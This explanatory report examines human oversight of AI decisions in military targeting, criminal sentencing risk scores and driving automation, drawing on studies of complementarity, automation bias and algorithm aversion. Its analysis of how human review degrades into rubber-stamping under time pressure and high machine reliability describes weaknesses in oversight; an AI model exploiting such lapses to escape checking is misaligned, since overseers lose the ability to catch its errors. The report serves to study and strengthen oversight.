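# Human decisions made with AI in military drones, criminal courts and cars

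## What does it mean to keep a human in the loop?

Keeping a human in the loop means giving a person some part in a decision that software prepares or carries out. The loop is the cycle in which a system takes in information, chooses an action and performs it. Armed forces, criminal courts and carmakers all keep a person formally in charge, but what that person does differs a good deal among them.

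The Maven Smart System is the US military's main AI targeting platform. CSIS, a Washington think tank, describes Pentagon demonstrations of it in *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* The software finds a vehicle in live drone video on a map screen and puts a yellow box around it. An officer in a targeting cell selects the box, compares the weapons in the area by distance, fuel and time to strike, picks one, orders the strike and watches the result on the same screen. American forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran.

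A judge in Wisconsin is about to sentence a man and finds in the file a report from COMPAS, a risk assessment tool that uses facts about a defendant to score the chance of missing court or being rearrested. The man's score is high, and the judge has also heard from him and from both lawyers. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) quotes the Wisconsin Supreme Court's ruling in *State v. Loomis* (2016) that COMPAS is "merely one tool available to a court". The court also ruled that a judge may rely on parts of the assessment and reject others.

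A driver on a motorway has her hands near the wheel while the car stays in its lane and keeps its distance from the lorry ahead. She has not had to do anything for twenty minutes. At roadworks, the lane markings end and the car begins to drift, and she has a second or two to notice.

### In, on and out of the loop

A human is in the loop when the machine's proposal takes effect only if a person approves it. A human is on the loop when the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. A human is out of the loop when the machine acts and nobody can intervene before the effect occurs. The officer and the judge are in the loop, and the driver is on the loop.

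Others define these terms differently. Crootof and colleagues, three American law professors, count anyone involved in a particular decision made with an algorithm as in the loop, including many people whom others would describe as on the loop. The magazine Outlook India, writing about treaty talks on autonomous weapons, notes that the three labels have no universally agreed legal standing.

A larger problem is that a person can count as in the loop and still control very little. In GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), the reporter Katrina Manson, who wrote a book on Maven, describes an army artillery targeter who was sceptical of the system at first, came round to it, and found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" with little view of why the software had flagged each target. This is one man's experience, reported second-hand, so it can't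 show how common the habit is, but he was in the loop by any definition. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) opens with a March 2026 statement by Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East, that humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot". That can be true even if the people making those decisions know little about why the software chose the targets. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reported that witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to secure control.

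Crootof and colleagues deliberately leave effectiveness out of their definition, because laws regularly put people into automated processes without making sure they can do the job. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, cite four conditions for effectiveness from earlier work by Sterz and colleagues: an adequate understanding of the system, the self-control to act on one's own judgement, the power to intervene effectively, and intentions that fit the purpose of the oversight. The targeter had the power to refuse but seems to have had little understanding of the system.

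The label also depends on where one draws the loop. Crootof and colleagues use the lift as their example. If the task is to move the cabin to a requested floor, nobody has been in the loop since lift operators disappeared; if the task includes choosing the floor, every passenger is in it. The same ambiguity is less comfortable in the case of a Russian drone that killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, on July 6, 2026. Human operators directed the drone towards the station, according to a New York Times investigation that Outlook India summarises, and onboard software then appears to have picked out the exact object to hit, probably propane tanks. People chose the place and software chose the object, so the strike had a human in the loop or lacked one depending on which choice counts as the decision. (The finding rests on Ukrainian officials, specialists and forensic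 work on the wreckage. Russia has not publicly confirmed it.)

*Human involvement in autonomous decision-making systems* draws on five months of fieldwork in an English social care department, where software scored older people for their risk of falling and a call centre phoned those above a threshold. Staff kept reminding one another that the software did not decide what care anyone received, because a person decided that on the phone. But the score had already determined who got a call. Similarly, the officer reviewing a target list can reject a vehicle in a yellow box, but she may never see a vehicle that the software missed.

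Chiodo and colleagues try to replace the labels with something more exact, and they borrow it from computability theory, the mathematics of what machines can compute. Suppose that a machine *T* can pause at certain points, put a question to an outside source and carry on with the answer. Mathematicians call the source an oracle. Here the oracle is the person, whom the theory represents as a function *f* from questions to answers. A question counts as a "real query" only if the machine's path forks at that point and the branches do not all have the same set of possible outputs. The person may also stop the machine at any question, but stopping does not count as an output. The number of real queries then sorts the arrangements:

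- With none, the person can halt the machine or let it finish, and whatever comes out is the same whoever sits there. The authors call this trivial monitoring.
- With exactly one, after which the machine halts and gives the person's answer as its output, the person picks the result. This is endpoint action (in the mathematics, a many-one reduction).
- With more than one, and no fixed limit, person and machine work the result out between them. This is involved interaction (a Turing reduction).

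Their example is a route planner, which can offer the driver one route to accept or reject, offer several to choose from, or go back and forth with the driver about when to leave, where to stop and what to avoid.

By this measure, a targeter who can only accept or reject is doing trivial monitoring. Chiodo and colleagues equate that with being on the loop, although the usual definition puts the targeter in the loop. The officer in the opening scene has a real choice of weapon, but she may only be able to veto the target.

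### Advice and action

The formalism treats a person's answer to a machine's request and an unprompted interruption as the same kind of input, though its authors acknowledge that the difference matters for safety. It matters because people get tired, look away and run out of time, and the outcome then depends on what happens when they do nothing.

When a machine only gives advice, nothing happens until a person acts. Decision-support software works this way, ranking, scoring or recommending options and leaving the decision to a person. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) puts Maven in this class because a request to strike goes to the chain of command for approval. When the machine itself acts, the person must step in to stop it. An officer who leaves her desk approves no strikes, but a car keeps going if its driver falls asleep. Advice also gives the person a built-in moment to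 decide, whereas someone supervising a machine in action has to notice unaided when a decision is needed.

Many weapons combine the two. Ukraine's defence ministry describes interceptor drones that can guide themselves to the target once an operator has selected the incoming aircraft and given the command to engage, Outlook India reports. Automated air defences go further and complete engagements without human intervention, though War on the Rocks' *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* stresses that they do so within narrow limits and using parameters that people set in advance.

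Having to decide quickly can erode the distinction between AI advice and machine action. Probasco reports that Army leaders hope Maven will let firing units make 1,000 decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. One person making them all would have 3.6 seconds for each. If the roughly 20 people in the targeting cell she studied split the decisions evenly and did nothing else, they would have 72 seconds for each. As the time per decision shrinks, approval at some point becomes a formality, and the AI's advice becomes machine action with a short delay. *Human involvement in autonomous decision-making systems* adopts the term "quasi-automation" for cases where people merely rubber-stamp an otherwise automatic system's output, and notes that employers often give their staff neither the training nor the time to do anything else.

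Three terms describe how people respond to a machine's output. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output, or to rely on the absence of an alert, when other available evidence shows the machine to be wrong. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is more accurate than one's own judgement. An override is any decision a person makes that departs from what the machine recommended or was doing, whether or not it is wise.

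### What each driving level asks of the driver

Cars have the most developed vocabulary for describing the human's role. SAE International, an engineering standards body, has published its levels of driving automation since 2014. They run from 0 (no driving automation) to 5 (driving everywhere in all conditions), and levels 2, 3 and 4 are the ones that change the human's job. The levels describe features rather than whole vehicles, so one car can have features at several levels. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) excludes systems that only warn the driver, because they neither automate the driving task nor change the driver's role in it.

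At Level 2, or supervised driving automation, the car steers, brakes and accelerates, but the person at the wheel must watch the road throughout. PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a handout from a public education campaign, tells that person "you are driving", even with feet off the pedals and hands not steering. This means the driver must steer, brake or accelerate whenever safety requires it, whether or not the car gives any sign of trouble.

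At Level 3, the person is not driving while the feature is on and does not have to watch the road, but must stay available and drive when prompted. The usual example is a system that handles traffic jams. Taking back control is called a takeover. At Level 3 the car should prompt it, while at Level 2 the driver often has to notice the need first. *Levels of Automation*, from the US road safety regulator NHTSA, describes Level 2 as "you drive, you monitor" and Level 3 as "system drives, you must be available to take over upon request".

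At Level 4 the person is a passenger. The feature works only under limited conditions, such as within one city, but under those conditions it never needs a human to take over. A driverless taxi is the standard example. The line between Levels 3 and 4 has been hard to define, and clarifying it was the main change in the standard's last major revision, according to SAE International's *SAE Revises Levels of Driving Automation* (2021). The website Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* offers a useful test: when the car prompts someone to drive, must they respond to keep the car safe, or only to reach the destination? In the second case, ignoring the prompt means the car parks and the person arrives late.

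By the usual labels, a Level 2 driver is on the loop and a Level 4 passenger is out of it. A Level 3 driver doesn't fit the labels well, because they must take over when asked but don't have to watch the road. Crootof and colleagues observe that even a fully self-driving car could have a human in the loop in practice if the law gave its occupant reasons to take the controls.

### The three settings side by side

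The table gives typical cases. A strike that staff plan over several days has more in common with the courtroom than its column suggests.

| | Proposed military target | Risk score in court | Supervised driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time available | Seconds to hours, depending on the target and the length of the queue | Minutes at a bail hearing, days or weeks before a sentence | Often a second or two |
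| What the person knows and the machine lacks | The commander's purpose, recent orders, word from people on the ground | The defendant's own account, the lawyers' arguments, a new job or a sick child | The meaning of a police officer's wave or a ball rolling into the road |
| Do errors become visible? | Often late or never: video shows what the weapon hit, less often who was there | On one side only: a released defendant may be rearrested, but nobody sees what a jailed one would have done | Usually at once |
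| Who bears them? | People near the strike, sometimes friendly troops | The defendant if the score is too high, a later victim if it is too low | The driver, passengers and others on the road |
| Can anyone reverse the decision? | Sometimes until impact, never after | Partly: a court can release someone but cannot give back the time in jail | Until the crash |

Drivers get the fastest feedback on their decisions but have the least time to use it. Judges have time, but their feedback is one-sided, because a judge who jails too many people will rarely see a case that proves it. Targeting staff can be short of both time and feedback, and their information advantage over the software is the least certain of the three. Maven was drawing on 179 data sources at US Central Command in 2024, CSIS reports, so an officer may know things that aren't in the software's data but can't review everything that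 is. Outsiders end up doing part of the checking. For example, *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi's (2026) investigation for the casualty-recording group Airwars, found no evidence that early military AI in Somalia had reduced harm.

### What the person is there to do

Lawmakers who require a human in the loop rarely say what purpose the human should serve. Crootof and colleagues list nine possible roles, and four purposes cover most of what people hope to gain from human involvement in these three settings.

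One purpose of keeping a human in the loop is to catch errors. Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS that accused people of benefit fraud, sent questionnaires to mailboxes that many of them never checked, and began taking money from their wages and tax refunds, all without human involvement. A later audit found that 93% of these accusations were wrong, compared with 44% of those in which a human reviewer took part. The reviewed cases may have differed from the rest, so we can't attribute the whole gap to the reviewers, who still let many false accusations through.

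A human can also supply context. An estimate that is sound for a population can be wrong for a particular patient or defendant. Crootof and colleagues give the example of software that calculates a treatment's risk on the assumption that blood transfusions are available, when the patient is a Jehovah's Witness who will refuse one. Judges also supply context when they adjust a sentence for circumstances that the guidelines leave out. But Crootof and colleagues caution that every case is unusual in some way, and a person who tailors every result loses the consistency that was a reason for using the software.

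A person may also be kept in the loop so that someone is answerable for the decision. Crootof and colleagues think it is legitimate to hold someone responsible if they have the power, information, judgement and time to make the final decision. But institutions can just as easily blame an operator who has none of these, whom the anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls a moral crumple zone. The demand for meaningful human control, which is common in the debate on autonomous weapons, is partly an attempt to prevent this by requiring that people have understanding, time and power before they can be blamed.

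The last purpose is to give the affected person a human hearing. Some hold that letting software decide something as grave as prison is degrading, however accurate the software is. A more modest view is that a human matters because of what a human can do, such as listen, give reasons and change course. A 2021 study by Martin and Waldman, which Crootof and colleagues cite, found that people saw a legal decision as less legitimate when AI took a larger part in it. However, the source of the data affected their views far more, and a decision can look legitimate without being so.

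The purposes of keeping a human in the loop can conflict. A judge who hears a defendant out and then departs from an accurate risk score may make a worse prediction but still fulfil the purpose of the hearing. A driver is there almost entirely to catch the system's errors and take over when it fails. Whether the human check is working therefore depends on its purpose, and accuracy measures only part of it.

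Some of the remaining roles have little to do with the quality of the decision. A person may be there to slow the process down, which is sometimes useful, to preserve a job, or only to show that somebody did something about the risks of automation. Crootof and colleagues suspect that many humans in the loop today serve that last purpose, though they give no count.

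## Do a person and a machine together decide better than either alone?

Of the purposes of a human check, only catching errors and supplying context should produce more correct decisions, so they are the easiest to measure. The usual standard is complementarity, which means that the person and machine together do better than either alone. A weaker standard, which researchers call augmentation, requires only that the person do better with the machine than without it. If a judge predicts better with a risk score than without it, but still worse than the score alone, there is augmentation without complementarity, and her review has reduced accuracy.

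### When a check adds accuracy

Suppose that a machine is right with probability *p* and that a person reviews each of its answers. She keeps its right answers with probability *r* and corrects its wrong ones with probability *c*. The pair is right if the machine was right and she left the answer alone, or if the machine was wrong and she fixed it:

joint accuracy = *pr* + (1 − *p*)*c*

The machine alone would have scored *p*. The person therefore adds accuracy only if she corrects more errors than she introduces:

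(1 − *p*)*c* > *p*(1 − *r*)

Suppose the machine is right in 90% of cases (*p* = 0.9), and the person keeps 90% of its right answers (*r* = 0.9) and corrects half of its wrong ones (*c* = 0.5). In 1,000 cases, the machine gets 900 right and 100 wrong. The person corrects 50 of the wrong answers but overturns 90 of the right ones. The pair therefore scores 0.81 + 0.05 = 0.86, compared with 0.9 for the machine alone. To match the machine while still correcting half of its errors, she could overturn at most 50 of the 900 right answers, so *r* would have to be at least about 0.944.

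The same condition can also be written as *c*/(1 − *r*) > *p*/(1 − *p*). In a yes-or-no task, the left side is how many times more likely she is to override a wrong answer than a right one. If the machine is right 90% of the time, she needs a ratio above nine, but hers here is five. If it is right 99% of the time, she needs a ratio above ninety-nine. A more accurate machine therefore requires a higher ratio from its reviewer, even if her skill and attention haven't changed, because it leaves her fewer errors to correct and more right answers to override by mistake.

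If there are more than two possible answers, a person can also replace one wrong answer with another, which leaves accuracy unchanged. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026), which concerns methods for overruling the most common answer among several AI outputs, gives a formula that covers this case. If *R* overrides turn a wrong answer into a right one and *D* do the reverse, accuracy over *N* cases changes by (*R* − *D*)/*N*. In the example, that is (50 − 90)/1,000, a loss of four percentage points.

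Some models of human review leave out this problem. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) assumes that reviewers are always right (*r* = *c* = 1), a deliberate simplification that allows it to focus on other parts of the system. Under this assumption, a human check could never do harm.

### When some errors cost more than others

Accuracy counts every mistake equally. Suppose the 1,000 cases are vehicles that targeting software proposes to strike, 900 of them military and 100 civilian. The same reviewer rejects 50 of the civilian vehicles and, by mistake, 90 of the military ones. The pair's accuracy is still 0.86, but the reviewer has prevented strikes on 50 civilian vehicles as well as 90 military ones. Anyone who thinks hitting a civilian vehicle is more than 1.8 times as bad as missing a military one (90 divided by 50) should prefer the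 pair to the software alone.

Her review can also raise accuracy and still do more harm than good. If she keeps 96% of the machine's right answers, she corrects 50 errors and introduces 36, so the pair scores 0.914 and beats the machine alone. But if each error she introduces does twice the harm of each one she corrects, the 36 new errors outweigh the 50 corrections.

No experiment can settle what the ratio should be. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI in criminal courts, point out that jailing more defendants tends to reduce crime. A strict judge tries not to release people who will offend, and so jails more people who would not have, while a lenient judge does the reverse. Two courts with identical values of *p*, *r* and *c* could therefore reasonably disagree about whether the judge improves on the tool.

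### What the person knows, and what misleads her

People can correct a machine reliably only if they have information to base the correction on. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a judge's prediction as a function *g*(*X*, *U*, *ε*). Both the judge and the risk assessment tool have the recorded facts, *X*, such as age and criminal history. Only the judge sees *U*, further relevant facts such as a job the defendant started last week. She also picks up noise, *ε*, which consists of irrelevant signals such as how she ruled in the previous case. She can go wrong because she responds to the noise, or because *g* itself is poor, for instance a rule of thumb that gives one striking fact too much weight.

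Complementarity requires the further facts to outweigh the noise. As an invented example, suppose that the tool makes the best possible use of *X*, and that the facts it lacks typically move a defendant's true risk up or down by 10 percentage points. The tool's estimate is then typically off by 10 points. A judge who knows those facts can correct for them, but if irrelevant impressions typically push her estimate up or down by 15 points, she ends up further off than the tool. She could still beat the tool if her impressions were unrelated to the facts and she moved away from the score by only about three-tenths as much as she felt inclined to. Her typical error would then fall to about 8 points. Her private information is useful at any level of noise, provided she knows how much weight to give it.

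The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the standard example of *U* in the 1950s. A formula that predicts a man's weekly trip to the cinema will be wrong if he has just broken his leg, and anyone who sees the cast should overrule the formula. But people may think they have spotted such an exception when they haven't. In one study of bail that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi review, a model trained to imitate the judges did better at reducing crime than the judges did, which suggests that much of what the model left out of their decisions was noise.

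### What the experiments found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis in Nature Human Behaviour, is the largest test of complementarity before the spread of language models. It pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, each of which measured the person alone, the machine alone and the two together. Effects are given as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, so that results on different scales can be combined. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

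On average, people did much better with the machine than without it (*g* = 0.64), but the pairs did worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The pairs did worse than the better of the two when participants chose among fixed options (−0.27), as in about 85% of the effect sizes, and better when participants created something open-ended, such as a text or an image (+0.19). The estimate for open-ended tasks comes from only 34 effect sizes and the true effect could be zero, but the difference between the two kinds of task is statistically significant. The decisions in this report's three settings are choices among fixed options, or close to it.

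Relative skill mattered even more. Pairs did better than either member alone when the person was the stronger one (+0.46), but worse than the machine alone when the machine was stronger (−0.54). One set of experiments kept the interface, the pool of participants and the AI's accuracy (73%) the same across two tasks. On fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55% and the pairs 69%, which was worse than the AI alone. On photographs of birds, people alone scored 81% and the pairs 90%. Because *p* was the same in both tasks, the bar for the reviewer was the same, and the difference must lie in *r* and *c*. This fits Vaccaro and colleagues' suggestion that people who are good at a task are also better at telling when to trust the machine.

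Few studies publish enough detail to calculate *r* and *c*. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) collects seven clinical studies that do. Clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw the AI's and then gave a final one. Here, keeping the AI's right answer includes switching to it from a wrong first diagnosis. The table gives *r* and *c* for four of the seven studies, calculated from the published counts.

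| | Person alone | AI alone (*p*) | *r* | *c* | *r* needed to match the AI | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| Heart traces (ECG) | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.29 | 0.88 | 0.66 |
| Spinal X-rays | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| Colorectal endoscopy | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.42 | 0.84 | 0.80 |

The radiologists reading knee scans corrected two-thirds of the AI's errors but still did worse than the AI alone, because they rejected a fifth of its right answers. The endoscopists corrected well under half of their AI's errors but rarely rejected a right answer, and together with the AI they did better than either alone. Campagner and colleagues prove a test for cases in which the AI is more accurate than the person and the final decision never departs from an answer they share. In these cases, the pair does better than either alone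 if, and only if, people who keep their own answer when the AI disagrees are right more than half the time. The radiologists kept their own answer 440 times and were right 202 times, which is less than half.

In three of the seven studies, clinicians and the AI did better together than either did alone, and in all three the clinicians were already more accurate than the AI. Campagner and colleagues call the pattern in the other four a "dominance trap" and suggest that a strong AI can discourage people from correcting it. They may be right, but their data can't rule out the simpler explanation that a strong AI makes fewer mistakes for people to correct. Most of the studies used a simulated AI, and the spinal study, which had the largest gain, involved only 12 images.

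### Replies and newer evidence

Critics have questioned how far the 2024 average generalises. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the loss disappears when only the studies from 2022 and 2023 are counted. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) objects that the experiments mostly tested systems that sort things into categories, and predate today's leading language models.

In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) re-examined the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis and argue that the experiments gave people little chance to learn. The typical study had one session, with no practice and no feedback on whether each answer was right, and the median number of trials was 30. Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions with such feedback. Results leaned positive with feedback (+0.12) and negative without it (−0.17),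 though neither figure is clearly different from zero. The difference was larger when the AI also explained its answers (+0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without). This suggests that an explanation helps people who can find out whether it was any good. But no study in the set varied feedback experimentally, so other differences between the studies could be responsible.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) published a replication on generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* in October 2026. They had AI agents search the literature, read the papers and extract the numbers, which produced 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. People again did better with AI than without it (*g* = 0.53), and the pairs again did worse than the better of the two alone (−0.35, or −0.20 without outliers). The studies hardly overlap with the earlier set, so the replication is informative, and it counts against the hope that the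 loss was fading. It is not fully independent, since the same three researchers ran it. They also checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage. Only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes come with a measurement of the AI alone, so most research on working with generative AI can't be used to test for complementarity.

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, found little gain from combining people's judgment with a model's. They gave questions on general knowledge, long documents and deception to more than 420 people recruited online and to GPT-5-mini, a small language model. The model alone scored 68.9%. On another 8.9% of items, people were right and the model was wrong, so always choosing the correct answer between the two would have added almost nine points. A rule that chose by confidence added only 0.4 points, because the model was about as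 confident when wrong as when right. Xu and colleagues then took the items on which the model was least sure and showed people its two most likely answers, with explanations. Human accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, against 37.7% for the model alone, a difference too small to mean much. People improved by 17.4 points where the model's suggestion was right but by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points where it was wrong, so the help led them to agree with the model more than to correct it.

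People and machines sometimes do decide better together. In the question-answering contests of *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), people working with more than one AI got 81.7% of answers right. People alone got slightly more than a third right, and choosing the best AI on the team for each question would have got about three-quarters right. Only 7.7% of the final answers differed from what both AIs had proposed, so the people contributed mainly by choosing well between the AIs' answers. A judge with one score or a driver with one car rarely has several proposals to choose from.

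### Do the results carry over to courts, cars and weapons?

Laboratory studies of risk prediction usually give lay people a short description with the same facts the algorithm gets. This leaves out both the additional facts that are a judge's main advantage and the noise that is her main handicap, so the results could overstate or understate how well judges predict. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi add that in one well-known experiment, where untrained people did about as well as COMPAS, participants learned immediately whether each prediction was right. People did considerably worse in studies without that feedback. Judges seldom get it, and nobody can directly observe *r* and *c* for the defendants they jail. Judges also weigh things that a prediction task leaves out, such as what punishment a crime deserves. The only randomised field trial so far found no significant change in judges' error rates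 when they had a risk score, which doesn't contradict the laboratory results.

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) comes closer to real court work. A default judgment is a ruling against someone who never answered the claim, and a reviewer checks that the paperwork supports it. Reviewers with an AI assistant were 5.3 points more accurate than those without one and took 24% to 34% less time. This is evidence of augmentation, a gain over unaided people. It suggests that AI help can be worthwhile for checking documents against fixed requirements, which is much easier to verify than a forecast about a person.

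The experiments apply least well to cars. In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 meta-analysis, a person received the AI's input and then made the final decision. A driver supervising a car gets no proposal to consider, so *c* depends on attention and reaction time as much as on judgement. She may still be worth having even if most of her interventions are unnecessary, because a needless touch on the brake is usually harmless and a missed hazard can kill. Quick feedback ought to help her learn, but she gets few chances to learn from failures if the car is reliable.

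Target review is more like the laboratory experiments, since an officer considers proposals one at a time, but she may have far less time for each. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked computer scientists and psychologists to check an AI's marking of 82 student answers in 20 minutes, or under 15 seconds each. Participants often tried to check every answer, and found this ineffective and frustrating. The study was qualitative, and marking is a much milder task than targeting, but the same time pressure would presumably lower *c* in a targeting cell.

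The formula's single *c* for all errors also hides a weakness in target review, where *c* may be close to zero for things the software overlooked, such as a school beside a listed vehicle. When armed forces don't learn who was at the site of a strike, they can't calculate *p*, *r* or *c* from their own operations, and their reviewers have little chance to learn which proposals they should have refused.

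## Why do people follow wrong advice and reject good advice?

A reviewer can let a machine's wrong answers stand, which lowers *c* in the formula above, or overturn its right answers, which lowers *r*. Armed forces have had fatal accidents of both kinds. In 2003, errors in the tracking and identification software of the American Patriot missile system contributed to two accidents that killed three people. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) attributes them partly to an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings. In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, substituted their own wrong judgement.

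Psychologists distinguish two forms of automation bias. People make errors of commission when they follow a wrong prompt, and errors of omission when they miss something because the machine didn't flag it.

### The monitoring experiment

In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick compared people doing a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. The participants were 80 undergraduates, not pilots. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes them as student volunteers. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, gives the details of what appears to be the same experiment.

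Each student used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target. Meanwhile, they had to press a button whenever they passed a waypoint on a map or a gauge entered its red zone. There were 100 such events over eight trials. Half the students had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. It failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction on six others. The experimenters had told these students that the aid could fail but that the gauges and map were always right, so anyone who checked could have caught all twelve failures.

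Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six, and only one followed none.

But the students with the aid did better overall, getting 88.7 of the 100 events right, compared with 83.7 for those without it. They got about 11 more events right because of its correct prompts, but about two fewer because it failed to prompt them and about four fewer because its instructions were wrong. A student who followed the aid throughout would have got 88 right, so the students' own checking added almost nothing. On these figures, the students without the aid did better only on the events where it failed, although the abstract of the 1999 paper reports, without this qualification, that they outperformed those with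 it.

On average, the students underestimated the aid, guessing that it announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%, so thinking too highly of it probably doesn't explain their errors. They also didn't put the attention it saved them into other parts of the task, since their tracking was no better than the other group's and they found the task just as hard. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and waypoints made more errors of both kinds.

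### Why people stop checking

A person who follows a wrong prompt may have seen the contrary evidence and dismissed it, or may never have looked at it. To separate these explanations, Skitka gave 70 students a written scenario in which a flight computer reports a fire in one engine while the gauges show that the other engine is failing. The students knew how reliable each source was and chose which engine to shut down under 18 combinations of reliability and risk. Their average was 0.01 on a scale from −1 (always follow the gauges) to +1 (always follow the computer). Similar scenarios about a car and a nuclear plant gave averages of −0.01 and 0.04. The students showed no general preference for the computer when they saw both readings, and Skitka concluded that those in the flight task had mostly failed to look at the contrary evidence.

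This is reasonable evidence, but a written scenario gives people information that a busy operator has to look for. Later laboratory work suggests that some operators do look at the contradicting instrument but then discount it or fail to take in what it shows.

Skipping a check can also be sensible in any single case. Suppose a check takes ten seconds and always reveals any error. Finding one error takes an average of 100 seconds of checking if the machine is wrong once in ten cases, but 1,000 seconds if it is wrong once in a hundred. This fits a review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Drivers who supervise a reliable car face a similar problem.

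People are also more likely to follow an alarm than a reassurance. In the nuclear scenario, students tended to side with whichever source recommended shutting down the reactor. Their average was 0.36 (toward the computer) when the computer recommended a shutdown and −0.38 (toward the gauges) when the gauges did. This preference was stronger when a missed fault could release radiation. The students seem to have been guarding against the worse outcome more than deferring to a machine, so some apparent automation bias may be caution.

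Anchoring works differently, because it can affect someone who does check. People who see a number first tend to start from it and adjust too little. Suppose a judge would put a defendant's risk of rearrest at 30% from the file alone. If she sees a score of 60% before she reads the file, she might lower her estimate only to 50%. If she writes down her own 30% before she sees the score, she might raise it to 40%. She has the same information in both cases, but her final estimate stays closer to the number she started from.

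People trained in a task can still be swayed by wrong advice. Dratsch and colleagues found in 2023 that radiologists at every level of experience read mammograms less accurately when a decision-support system gave them wrong recommendations.

### Losing trust after a visible error

People also reject advice that would have helped them. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five experiments on when this happens. In one, 361 people played admissions officers and predicted how well real business students had done compared with their classmates. A statistical model made predictions from the same data. Before the main task, one group saw how accurate their own forecasts were, one saw how accurate the model's were, one saw both and one saw neither. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on their own forecasts or the model's for ten more students. Each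 forecast within five percentiles of the student's actual result earned a dollar.

People who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it, although it would have earned them $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for their own forecasts. Across the five experiments, 83% of those who saw both their own results and the model's saw the model do better, and they were still among the least likely to bet on it.

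An experiment with 206 people confirmed this pattern under three different payment rules. Two more, with 410 and 1,036 people recruited online, used the task of ranking US states by their number of departing airline passengers, where the model had a much larger advantage. People's average error was 90% to 97% larger than the model's, compared with 15% to 29% in the admissions task. Seeing the model's results still made people less likely to choose it, although in the smaller experiment the effect was no longer statistically significant among those who had seen the model outperform the human forecasts. In the last experiment, 354 people chose between the model's forecasts and a stranger's. Those who had seen the model's results were again less likely to choose it, so wounded pride can't be the whole explanation.

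People held the model's mistakes against it more than they held their own against themselves. In the first experiment, their confidence in the model fell from about 3.1 to about 2.6 on a five-point scale after they saw its results, while seeing their own results made no significant difference to their confidence in themselves. Many had also started with unrealistic expectations. In the largest experiment, people who had seen no results expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it ranked only six correctly. They expected to get about 17 right themselves and got about two. Participants rated people as better than the model at learning from mistakes, which may explain why they forgave human errors more easily. If a forecaster can improve, a past error is a weaker guide to the next forecast.

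The effect could be modest. In the largest experiment, among people who thought the model more likely than themselves to make a perfect forecast, 55% bet on it if they had seen its results and 63% if they hadn't. The choice was also all or nothing, whereas with most decision support a person can accept one recommendation and reject the next. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, found that people would use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts even slightly.

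If people lose trust in software because they see it make errors, the loss should be greatest where they find out quickly that it was wrong. A driver feels the car brake for a shadow, but judges and military targeting staff seldom get such immediate feedback. Errors they never discover can't reduce their trust, so they have less protection against over-reliance than the laboratory results alone would suggest.

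### Advice on identifying aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn tested how much people rely on advice in a military task, with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell their own side's aircraft from the enemy's by features such as the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they classified ten partly hidden aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn randomised whether the recommendation was right.

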